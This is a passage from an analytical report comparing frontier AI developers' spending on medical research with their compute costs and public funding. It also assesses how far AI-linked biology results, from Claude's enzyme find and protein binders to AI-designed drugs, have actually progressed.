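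In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Taylor listed four areas for this money in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Some of the $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion, so the two figures can't simply be added. The Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen to run the medical work. He had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

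The first medical programme is for Alzheimer's. Trefethen wrote in *AI for Alzheimer's* in April that the Foundation was finalising more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. He named several collaborators, including the Arc Institute in California, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and the University of California, San Francisco, but did not list all six institutions or give the size and duration of each grant.

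The money will pay for five kinds of work:

- mapping the many causes of the disease, by changing genes and conditions in small clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory
- designing new drugs with AI and testing them in cells and animals
- building open collections of data on what drugs do and how the disease progresses
- finding biomarkers, measurable signs of disease in blood or elsewhere, that could make diagnosis and trials easier
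- testing cheap treatments whose patents have expired, such as the older shingles vaccine

The last item is something a charity can fund but a company usually won't. There is some evidence that the shingles vaccine reduces the risk of dementia, but a trial is expensive, and nobody can charge a high price for a drug that any manufacturer may copy. Trefethen gives this as a reason for the Foundation to pay.

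In September the Foundation added more than $125 million for medical data. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that many breakthroughs will need new measurements as well as more intelligent models, and that no single institution has enough reason to pay for data that everyone can use. The history of AlphaFold and Amodei's 2024 point about missing data both support this.

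One grant goes to OpenADMET, which will measure how the body absorbs and distributes molecules and hold public competitions to predict the results. Another goes to CTD Commons, which will try to obtain the regulatory files of abandoned drugs so that researchers can learn from failures that companies normally keep private. A third will pay the University of North Carolina to collect data for personalised cancer vaccines.

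Even $125 million doesn't buy much data. Redoing an average protein structure would cost $100,000, so the money would pay for about 1,250 structures, while AlphaFold drew on about 100,000.

ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reported the North Carolina grant on the same day as the data programme. The $40 million is almost certainly part of the $125 million, so adding both figures would count it twice. Without the double counting, the two programmes total at least $225 million.

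By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants across all its programmes over the previous eight months, but had paid out only several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Its approvals therefore reached the year's target about four months early. The $225 million for Alzheimer's and medical data is about 23% of the approved total, though some medical grants may not be public yet. The other grants include $50 million for 163 community nonprofits in areas such as local journalism and the arts, which the OpenAI Foundation announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

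At $1 billion every eight months, the Foundation would need almost 17 years to give away $25 billion, even if every grant counted towards the pledge. Nothing obliges it to go faster. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year, which for $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. But Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which has no such minimum. The Foundation would find it hard to sell $8 billion of its OpenAI shares every year, though, because they don't yet trade on a stock exchange.

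### Founders' fortunes

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges are not legally binding and have no deadline, and the founders haven't reserved any fixed part for medicine. They could still be worth more than everything else in this section. If each founder held 1% of a company worth $1.8 trillion, an assumption made only to show the scale, the seven pledges would come to about $100 billion.

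The founders planned to raise a smaller sum sooner by selling shares in the offering, and their charitable donations over the next few years will show whether they are in a hurry. According to Mint's report on the prospectus, each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares, for $250 million at the assumed price of $74 a share, or $1.75 billion for all seven. If they gave away 80% of these proceeds, recipients would get $1.4 billion, about six times the OpenAI Foundation's Alzheimer's and data grants combined.

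Anthropic has also issued about 847 million shares to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary. They make up just under 5% of the company after the offering and are worth $63 billion at the assumed price. Each time the share price rises by another 50%, the board can add up to 2% more. The shares can't help patients or laboratories until the subsidiary sells them or gives them away. The reported terms don't set any aside for disease research, so only the money that reaches medical projects should count as money given to medicine.

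The Chan Zuckerberg Biohub's aim is as bold as anything the frontier developers have promised. Its funders, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, hope to "cure or prevent all disease" by the end of this century, more than sixty years after Amodei's deadline. Biohub runs on about $1 billion a year, which comes from the couple's fortune, not from Meta's budget, although Meta's advertising business created that fortune.

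Biohub declined to disclose the terms when it bought EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort*. The article is more favorable to OpenAI's approach to Alzheimer's, mainly because the Foundation stated the size of its grants and made clear that it was paying human researchers.

### The sums side by side

| Item | Amount | Status | Period | Whose money |
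|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company programmes** | | | | |
| Anthropic: Coefficient Bio | $400 million (reported) | Spent, in shares | One-off, 2026 | Anthropic's shareholders |
| Anthropic: Mithril Medicine | No public price | Spent | One-off, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: life-sciences staff, laboratory, drug programmes | No separate figure | Spent as it goes | Yearly | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: biology models and partnerships | No separate figure | Spent as it goes | Yearly | OpenAI |
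| Isomorphic Labs: funding round | $2.1 billion | Raised, mostly unspent | Probably several years | Isomorphic's investors |
| **Charitable gifts** | | | | |
| OpenAI Foundation: disease and AI resilience | $25 billion | Mostly pledged | No timetable | The Foundation, from OpenAI shares |
| of which Alzheimer's grants | Over $100 million | Committed | Years not stated | Same |
| of which medical data grants | Over $125 million | Committed | Years not stated | Same |
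| Anthropic founders: 80% of their shares | Depends on share price | Pledged, not binding | No timetable | The seven founders |
| Anthropic's public benefit subsidiary | $63 billion at $74 a share | Set aside, not only for medicine | No timetable | Anthropic's shareholders |
| Chan Zuckerberg Biohub | About $1 billion | Spent | Yearly | Chan and Zuckerberg |
| **For comparison** | | | | |
| Anthropic's compute | $18.9 billion | Spent | January–September 2026 | Anthropic |
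| OpenAI's compute | About $17 billion, probably less | Spent | 2025 | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's compute | No public figure | Spent | Yearly | Alphabet |
| US National Cancer Institute | About $7.2 billion | Spent | 2025 | American taxpayers |

Adding up the column of amounts would give a misleading total. The column mixes cash with shares and single-year amounts with open-ended promises, and the $25 billion already includes the two grant programmes.

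Some companies also look better in the table for reasons unrelated to generosity. Isomorphic looks strong because it works only on medicine and announced how much it raised. The table has no figure for OpenAI's own medical work, although the company may well spend more on it than the Foundation gives away. Anthropic's largest continuing expense in medicine is probably its staff and their use of Claude, which the table can't show.

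### One sound ratio and two bad ones

A ratio of two amounts is meaningful only if both cover the same organisation and period and are at the same stage, such as pledged or spent. Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient and its compute spending meet these conditions. It spent about $400 million on Coefficient in 2026 and $18.9 billion on compute in the first nine months of that year, so the purchase equalled 2.1% of the compute bill for those months. If the fourth quarter's bill matches the third's, the full-year figure will be 1.4%.

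This ratio covers only one purchase, and Anthropic's total for medicine is higher because it also includes Mithril, the laboratory and the staff. The ratio is also slightly generous to Anthropic, because the company paid for Coefficient in shares but has to pay for most of its chips in cash.

The same $400 million is 0.04% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, a share almost fifty times smaller. But this comparison is unfair to Anthropic because it sets one year's purchase against nearly two decades of bills. Some of those contracts run until 2045, and Anthropic will presumably spend more on medicine before then.

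The opposite error is to overstate what OpenAI gives to health by comparing its Foundation's entire $25 billion with one year of the company's compute spending, which was roughly $17 billion in 2025, or about two-thirds as much. If the Foundation spends the money evenly over ten years and gives half of it to health, medicine would receive $1.25 billion a year, or about 7% of the 2025 compute bill. If the spending is spread over twenty years, the yearly share would be less than 4%. Both percentages would be lower still against OpenAI's compute bills in later years, since its computing power has been growing so fast.

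No figure for OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 is public. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Cash burn is a poor substitute for compute spending because it measures costs minus income, so it would fall if OpenAI sold more subscriptions, even if the company bought just as many chips.

### Small beside compute, large beside charity

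The medical sums are tiny compared with the companies' other spending. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply operating costs of about $227 million a day, so the Foundation's $225 million for Alzheimer's and medical data would cover about one day of those costs. In the same quarter, Anthropic spent as much on compute every four days as it paid for Coefficient. If these companies regarded curing disease as their most urgent task, they would probably spend much more on it.

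One reasonable defence of the low spending is that biology can't absorb money as fast as a data centre can. A funder has to find good scientists, who then have to recruit staff and wait for cells and animals to grow. A laboratory that received $10 billion next year would probably waste much of it. Amodei argued in 2024 that many of the most important discoveries came from small, poorly funded projects. But if modest sums can achieve so much, the low spending is harder to excuse, because the developers could afford to give many more of them.

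The same sums look large next to ordinary medical charity. The BrightFocus Foundation, an American charity that funds research on Alzheimer's and two eye diseases, says it has awarded more than $330 million in over fifty years. The OpenAI Foundation announced two-thirds of that amount between April and September 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are also large for the field of AI and Alzheimer's. According to the Keck School of Medicine of USC, the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has given a total of $30.7 million to AI4AD, a group of institutions that uses AI to study the disease. OpenAI's first round of Alzheimer's grants was more than three times as large. The Foundation may already be among the world's most important funders for scientists in this field.

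Public funding is still much larger. The National Institutes of Health spends about $3.8 billion a year on Alzheimer's and related dementias, so $100 million would add less than 3% to one year's budget. Every eleven or twelve days, the National Cancer Institute spends as much as the OpenAI Foundation's $225 million. But if half of the full $25 billion went to health over ten years, it would add $1.25 billion a year to medical research, or about a sixth of the National Cancer Institute's budget.

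## Checking what has been delivered, and what slows it

None of this money has yet produced an approved medicine, and most of it is too recent to have done so. So far, the developers have mostly laboratory results to show. The word "breakthrough" may appear in headlines both about a protein that binds to its target in a test tube and about a drug that helps patients in a Phase 3 trial, though about a decade of work separates the two. It therefore helps to know what stage each result has reached and who checked it.

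### AlphaFold and Claude's enzyme

AlphaFold 2 is probably still the best-verified biology result from any frontier developer, mainly because outsiders tested it. In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a recurring contest in protein prediction, gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. In July 2021 DeepMind released predictions for nearly every human protein, with scores showing which parts to trust. About 58% of the proteins' amino acids got a confident score.

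A protein's shape helps a chemist see where a compound might attach, but it doesn't show whether acting on that protein would help a patient. AlphaFold is therefore a tool for the earliest part of drug discovery. Transformer attributes AlphaFold's success to unusually good conditions. DeepMind had the Protein Data Bank and one well-defined kind of answer to produce, and biologists already knew how to check that answer.

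In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its own laboratory. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 leads to examine further. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short, repeated DNA sequences beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. The system, which Anthropic named ART, has a layout that resembles CRISPR's.

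Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had needed "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and Anthropic claims only that features around it, such as the repeats and the second protein, are new, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic published the work as a preprint, before other scientists had reviewed it. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new way to edit genes.

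A researcher at the University of Copenhagen then questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried in The Irish Times. The group says it had studied the system for four years. Anthropic disputes the group's account of how much Claude relied on its work.

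A match doesn't prove that Claude drew on the group's conversations. Other biologists were looking in similar places, and Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Anthropic could do the most to settle this by letting an outsider check whether the conversations reached Claude's training data or its agents. If they did, ART would be much weaker evidence of what Claude can discover unaided.

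Even if Anthropic is right about everything, ART is basic biology and a long way from a treatment. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and regulators approved the first CRISPR-based medicine in 2023.

### Molecules that work in the laboratory

Claude's best-documented work on drug discovery itself is a test from August 2026. Anthropic asked two Claude models to design binders, small proteins that latch on to a chosen target, for 15 different targets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) worked, with at least one success for 14 of the targets. The usual success rate is 10% to 15%. All 90 designs for the remaining target, a large, flexible bacterial protein with a smooth surface, failed.

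Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and measured the proteins, so the results are stronger evidence than a company's own tests. But most of the targets were well-known benchmarks in protein design, and Claude did much of the designing by running specialist models built by others. In IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions*, Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, called the work "not impressive", saying that the binders held on to their targets too weakly and that none worked inside cells. Anthropic agrees that binders aren't drugs. A drug must also be safe, survive in the body and reach the right tissue, and the tests measured none of this.

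OpenAI's best-known laboratory result is at a similarly early stage. In August 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that they had used GPT-4b micro to redesign two of the proteins that scientists use to turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, cells given the new versions showed more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells given the standard proteins. Retro ran the experiments, and both Retro and Altman, its investor, stood to gain from a good result.

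OpenAI has since reported improvements to laboratory methods. GPT-5 proposed changes that made a common way of copying DNA 79 times as efficient in tests by the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, and later helped cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by 40% at Ginkgo Bioworks. These improvements are not medicines, but they could still matter to medicine. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, argues that speeding up a widely used method by even 10% could speed up biology as a whole.

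In October 2026 Anthropic published results from companies that use Claude in drug programmes. Anthropic called the work early and mostly preclinical, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic uses Claude to generate 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy treatment*. Those companies ran the tests and Anthropic announced the results, so both had an interest in presenting them favourably.

Generate Biomedicines worked on CAR T-cell therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, add genes for a receptor that recognises cancer, and return the cells to the body. The therapy works in some blood cancers but has mostly failed against solid tumours. A cell can take only so much added DNA, so six scientists used Claude Code to shorten one component and make room for other instructions that might help. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving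 drugs*, the new version was about 70% shorter, and cells carrying it made roughly ten times as many receptors and killed cancer cells more effectively. These results come from laboratory cells, tested without the defences that a solid tumour has in a patient.

Divergence Labs wants to treat food allergies by removing IgE, a molecule that triggers allergic reactions, from immune cells. Claude generated about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. Early tests found three that could bind IgE and 20 that could dislodge it from the cells, or about one useful design for every 1,500 generated. The reports don't say how many designs Divergence made and tested, so the laboratory failure rate is unknown. Only three of the 20 seemed to dislodge IgE better than the standard medicine. The proposed drug has to both bind IgE and dislodge it, and the next step is to combine these functions.

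BigHat Biosciences used Claude with automated equipment to improve two of its existing antibody fragments. It made and tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks. The best version of one fragment, aimed at cancer, bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original and stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher. The best version of the other clumped more than 100 times more slowly. These improvements are useful because many promising antibodies fail on stability or clumping, but they don't show that either target is the right one to attack.

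### Eleven mice and a lot of paperwork

Mithril's programme is the furthest along of the work Anthropic owns, since it has results in animals. It targets LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy, which weakens the links between muscle fibres and the tissue around them. Mithril's antibodies are meant to connect the two. Infobae reports that at about six weeks of age, seven treated mice had nearly double the grip strength of four untreated ones, and nearly double the maximum force in one muscle.

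The measured effect is large, but the study can't show that the antibody caused it. Mithril's researchers assigned the treatment litter by litter instead of at random, so the treated mice may have been stronger to begin with. They also tested the treated group 126 to 161 days after the untreated one, and moved the colony in between. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. Mithril's own technical report recommends repeating the experiment with both groups tested at the same time, by people who don't know which mice got the drug.

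Anthropic released an unusually frank account of Claude's mistakes with this study. The team examined six errors, at least three of which reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. In one, Claude asked for less material per tube than the laboratory needed, but the team caught the mistake before anyone filled the tubes. Two errors in reviewing production data went unnoticed for more than four days. Claude did summarise a 341-page production report in under eight minutes, though Infobae's *Anthropic compra empresa de una sola persona que usó Claude* (2026) reports that this happened in a week the team picked as its best recent example.

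Claude already seems to save the most time on documents like these. Enveda, which looks for medicines in natural substances, gave it 1,061 pages of manufacturing records. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more, and the time people spent checking fell from more than 25 hours to under three. NDTV reports that it also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that normally takes about three months. Saving three months matters if the drug would otherwise have been waiting for the document, but much less if the document would have been ready anyway while a trial was running.

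The same caution applies to the claim in the letter from Anthropic's founders, quoted by Constantin, that Claude can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". Patients still have to finish the trial before the report can be completed. OpenAI is also interested in the administration of drug development. It agreed to buy Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents work out which trial dates will slip when a batch of a drug fails, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*.

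Bristol Myers Squibb is testing whether Claude can assess trial plans and estimate their chances of success, which could matter more than any of the uses above. Good estimates would stop companies spending years on drugs that will fail. So far the evidence is a company executive's remark that Claude's first analysis was "robust" and saved several days. A proper test would record Claude's estimates before the trials end and compare them with the results.

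### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Isomorphic Labs has already missed one date for its first human trials. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026. A year's delay is ordinary in drug development and is weak evidence against the technology. But this delay came before human trials, at a stage that depends largely on the company's own work.

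Other companies are further ahead. The earliest AI-designed drugs entered trials in 2020, and enough had finished by the end of 2023 for a first count, although Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew (2025) in November 2025 that the first wave was just entering early trials and that it was "too early to call it". *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in Phase 1, far above the industry average of 52%. In Phase 2, four of ten had succeeded, compared with an average of 29%, but with so few drugs the difference could easily be luck. AI may therefore be good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body without yet being better at choosing which biological targets they should act on.

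Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has some of the best published evidence. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the drug. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The results appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

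Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese drug maker Takeda, is closer to approval. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules as well as on machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Neither Claude nor ChatGPT had any part in designing it. Approval would probably produce headlines about the first AI-designed medicine, whether or not the description fits.

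Several earlier AI drugs failed. Exscientia's compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder, widely described as the first AI-designed drug in human trials, did not advance past Phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed in Phase 2, and Recursion dropped a drug for a blood vessel disease in 2025 after early signs of benefit didn't last.

As of August 2026, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, according to Transformer. The nearest thing to an exception is baricitinib, an arthritis pill from Eli Lilly. In February 2020, BenevolentAI's software helped researchers identify it as a possible treatment for Covid, and American regulators fully approved that use in May 2022. The process took only 27 months because the drug already existed and doctors knew it was reasonably safe.

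| Result | Stage reached | Who tested it | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Research tool | Contest organisers | Blind test and peer review |
| Claude's ART system | Basic biology | Anthropic | Preprint; credit disputed |
| Claude's protein binders | Start of drug discovery | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience | Outside measurements |
| OpenAI and Retro's proteins | Laboratory cells | Retro | Company report |
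| CAR T component, allergy and BigHat antibodies | Laboratory tests | Anthropic's partners | Company reports |
| Mithril's antibody | Mice | Mithril's contract laboratories | Not peer reviewed |
| Isomorphic's drugs | Not yet in trials in January 2026 | Isomorphic | No trial data |
| Rentosertib | Phase 2 | Hospitals in China | Peer reviewed |
| Zasocitinib | Phase 3 | Takeda | Company announcement, December 2025 |

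The Moderna cancer vaccine doesn't belong in this table, although people in Silicon Valley cited it in August 2026 as proof that AI was discovering cancer vaccines. Moderna makes each dose for one patient. It reads the genes of the patient's tumour and uses an algorithm to pick the mutations most likely to provoke the immune system. That is a real use of machine learning, but people came up with the vaccine, and the algorithm does one step of the work. Transformer says Phase 1 trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but the first trial actually began in 2017. The earlier date makes the vaccine an even worse example of what frontier models can do, and it shows how long a promising cancer treatment can spend in trials.

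### Why more intelligence may not be enough

Most critics of the ten-year forecast accept that AI will help, but doubt that intelligence is what biology mainly lacks. Trey Ideker leads a federally funded American programme to match cancer patients with treatments. In *The U.S. just bet $1 billion* (Roytburg, 2025), he says that cancer research is "more data-limited" than other fields that use AI. Developers can train a chatbot on the internet, while cancer researchers have only the records that hospitals are able and willing to share. Ideker expects doctors to be able to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030, but he would bet against AI designing new drugs for resistant tumours by then.

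It is hard to collect more of the right data because measuring a cell usually kills it. A biopsy shows a tumour at one moment, and researchers can't then watch the same cells become resistant to a drug. Old laboratory records are of limited help because scientists didn't keep them with AI in mind and often left out details that turn out to matter. A capable enough AI might get more from these records than people can, but it couldn't recover measurements that were never made.

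Common diseases also have many causes. Cystic fibrosis comes from faults in a single gene. Researchers found that gene in 1989, but Vertex Pharmaceuticals didn't win approval for a drug combination that helps most patients until 2019, and the combination doesn't cure them. "Cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, and a single tumour can contain cells with different mutations. A tumour can also send signals through the blood that prepare other organs for its spread, so a perfect model of every protein in the tumour would still miss part of the disease.

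McCarty illustrates this complexity with an experiment in mice. When scientists deleted a gene called Akt1, about 40% of the mice died as newborns and the other 60% seemed normal, apparently because related proteins compensated for its loss. Predicting a drug's effects on a person is much harder than predicting how a mouse will respond to losing one gene.

Experiments also take time. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Alzheimer's develops over decades, so proving that a drug prevents it requires following healthy people for years or finding an early sign that reliably predicts who will get it.

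Robots could do some of the work, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that they still struggle with laboratory biology. The work requires many small judgements about faint signals. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

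### What drug makers and doctors think of the deadline

Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly called Amodei's prediction "not likely" because much of biology is still unknown and because "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that trials in people determine how long the whole process takes. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) quotes an earlier interview in which Ricks argued that language models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learn from human language. He thought predicting protein structures was perhaps a thousandth of the problems in drug discovery, and he favoured many narrow models, each trained for one problem.

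Claude's binders are partial evidence against Ricks's view, since they show a language model doing well at a chemistry task a few months after his remarks. But they also support his view, because Claude succeeded by operating the kind of narrow models he recommends. Lilly's projects with Isomorphic and Nvidia show that Ricks does not oppose the technology.

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex, called the timelines "complete BS". According to Kalinic, he said Vertex had tested about 50 AI companies on roughly 10,000 compounds and none had produced a working drug on its own. That is extensive testing by a company that would profit if the tools worked. But "on its own" is a high standard, since no single tool produces a drug, and the results are weak evidence about models that didn't exist when Vertex ran the tests.

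Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, went further and called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. That claim is hard to defend, because the forecast assumes a technology nobody has seen. It is much easier to defend if it means that no known way of developing drugs could do it.

Some people in the industry are more hopeful. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis thinks new models could cut drug development from 12 years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. He knows the business well, but he also sits on Anthropic's board. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who runs Xaira Therapeutics, reported rapid progress in designing antibodies but told SynBioBeta that nobody would be "pushing a button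 anytime soon" to get a drug ready for trials.

Amodei's main reply, that drugs with large effects are quicker to test, is right up to a point. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. A cancer trial that needs 1,000 patients, recruits 50 a month and follows each for five years would take 80 months. With 250 patients it would take 65 months, because recruitment would be 15 months shorter but follow-up would still take five years.

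Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, makes the same objection in Transformer, arguing that a drug that is more likely to work doesn't take less time to prove effective. This is slightly too strict, since monitors can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. But they still have to wait until enough untreated patients have got worse to show the difference.

A better way to save those years would be to measure something that changes sooner. Both Amodei and Teslo want more reliable biomarkers, so that a trial could end when a blood test improves instead of when patients relapse or die. AI could help find them, but researchers need data from ordinary trials to learn which ones to trust, and relying on a bad one does harm. In 2021 American regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because it cleared a protein from the brain, although the evidence that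 it helped patients was mixed. Its maker abandoned it in 2024.

Amodei also wants regulators to move faster on drugs that work unusually well. Review takes 1.3 years on average, so abolishing it would save about an eighth of the time between the first human trial and approval. Changing what regulators require from trials could save more. Teslo would prefer more early trials, run sooner, while Amodei would require less of each trial.

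### A drug that starts trials in 2028

Amodei's decade, counted from the investor video, ends in November 2036. If Mithril's antibody enters trials at the end of 2028, just under eight years of that decade will remain. The table shows when the antibody would win approval if it succeeded at every stage.

| Assumption | Time for trials and review | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 2024 essay | About 1 year | End of 2029 |
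| Average time, cut in the same proportion as in Narasimhan's forecast | 6 to 7 years | 2035 |
| Average for 2011–2020 | 10.5 years | Mid-2039 |
| Average of the 20 latest approvals, as counted by a user on X | 14 years | End of 2042 |

The last row uses a count that Kalinic relays and nobody seems to have checked. At the 2011–2020 average, the drug would finish Phase 1 in spring 2031 and Phase 2 in late 2034. It would be about two years into Phase 3 when Amodei's decade ended. With Narasimhan's improvement, the drug would beat the deadline by about a year.

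A treatment for a rare disease could also move faster than average, because the trials are smaller and regulators sometimes accept earlier evidence. Only about 17% of rare-disease drugs that enter trials reach approval, though that is roughly twice the overall rate.

However, muscular dystrophy isn't one of the illnesses Amodei named in the video, and cancer trials are usually harder to shorten. If a cancer drug's Phase 3 trial had to follow every patient for five years, the last patient would have to join by November 2031 for the trial to finish within the decade. If the two earlier phases took an average amount of time, the drug would have had to enter human trials by the end of 2025.

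## Testing the defence that commerce pays for cures

Frontier developers answer critics who think they spend too little on medicine by saying that the business has to come first, because it pays for the technology that will produce the cures. Sam Altman gave a short version of this defence in October 2025, just after OpenAI launched its Sora video app. According to Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment*, a user on X had contrasted the app with Altman's recent remark about curing cancer with 10 gigawatts of compute.

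Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* quotes Altman's reply: "We do mostly need the capital for build AI that can do science." He added that almost all of OpenAI's research effort went into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He said new products would make people smile along the way and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

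Altman's claim is modest. He said only that he hoped Sora would earn something, not that it would pay for cures. "Science" includes physics as well as medicine, and "research effort" excludes the compute used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's total compute that year.

*OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* reports that some former OpenAI employees argue the consumer business can, in theory, serve the company's mission, because ChatGPT helps fund research and spreads the technology widely.

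| Claim | What should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales fund the compute that medicine will need | Medical spending rises with revenue | Revenue soars while medical work stays flat, or medical projects lose their chips first in a shortage |
| A company that neglects sales loses its lead and its influence | Developers that hold back fall behind, and patients are worse off | Medicine does just as well whichever company leads |
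| Governance keeps profit subordinate to the mission | Directors sometimes give up revenue for the mission, and somebody can make them do it | Nobody can enforce the duty, or it doesn't cover medicine |
| A general model will do more for biology than a specialised one | General models find drugs that specialised tools would have missed | Specialised tools do the important work at a fraction of the cost |

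### Medical spending as revenue grows

Anthropic's revenue was more than 80 times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2024. Its visible medical work also grew, from almost nothing to free credits for biologists, a $400 million acquisition, a laboratory and two drug programmes. The defence predicts this growth, but almost every department grows at a company expanding this fast. The share of revenue spent on medicine would be a better test, but Anthropic doesn't publish it. The acquisition cost about 1.2% of the nine months' revenue, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with.

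The OpenAI Foundation's grants have risen even faster than OpenAI's sales, from $7.6 million in 2024 to $1 billion in about eight months of 2026, though most of the money went to causes other than medicine. The increase came from shares the Foundation received in the restructuring. Their value depends partly on OpenAI's sales, so commerce is indirectly paying for these grants. Isomorphic Labs supports the defence less strongly, because its $2.1 billion came from investors who hope to profit from drugs and could have invested without any chatbot sales.

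A shortage of money doesn't explain why Anthropic's medical budget is small. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Those holdings are about 18 times the yearly budget of the US National Cancer Institute. Anthropic chose to sign the large compute contracts it has to pay for, and they help medicine only if medicine needs that much compute.

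Drug discovery probably needs more compute than it has, but much less than frontier developers are buying. After Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion, Hassabis told Fortune that more compute was the obvious way to speed up its work in the near term, though "not the same amount of compute an AGI lab needs".

The free AlphaFold database shows how much modest computing power can achieve. In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis told the video journalist Cleo Abram that his team had planned to let scientists request one protein at a time. During a meeting about the plan, he said, he worked out on his phone that DeepMind could predict the shape of all 200 million known proteins within a year. At the ten seconds per protein he cited, that would take one machine 63 years, or 64 machines about a year.

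Sora turned out to be a poor way to pay for science. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, which was using a lot of compute when every frontier developer was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Altman said that the company needed to concentrate its compute on a next generation of "automated researchers and companies", as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Automated researchers might one day work on disease, but OpenAI split up its science group in April 2026. The closure shows that OpenAI will drop a product that uses too much compute, but not that the compute went to biologists.

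### Falling behind

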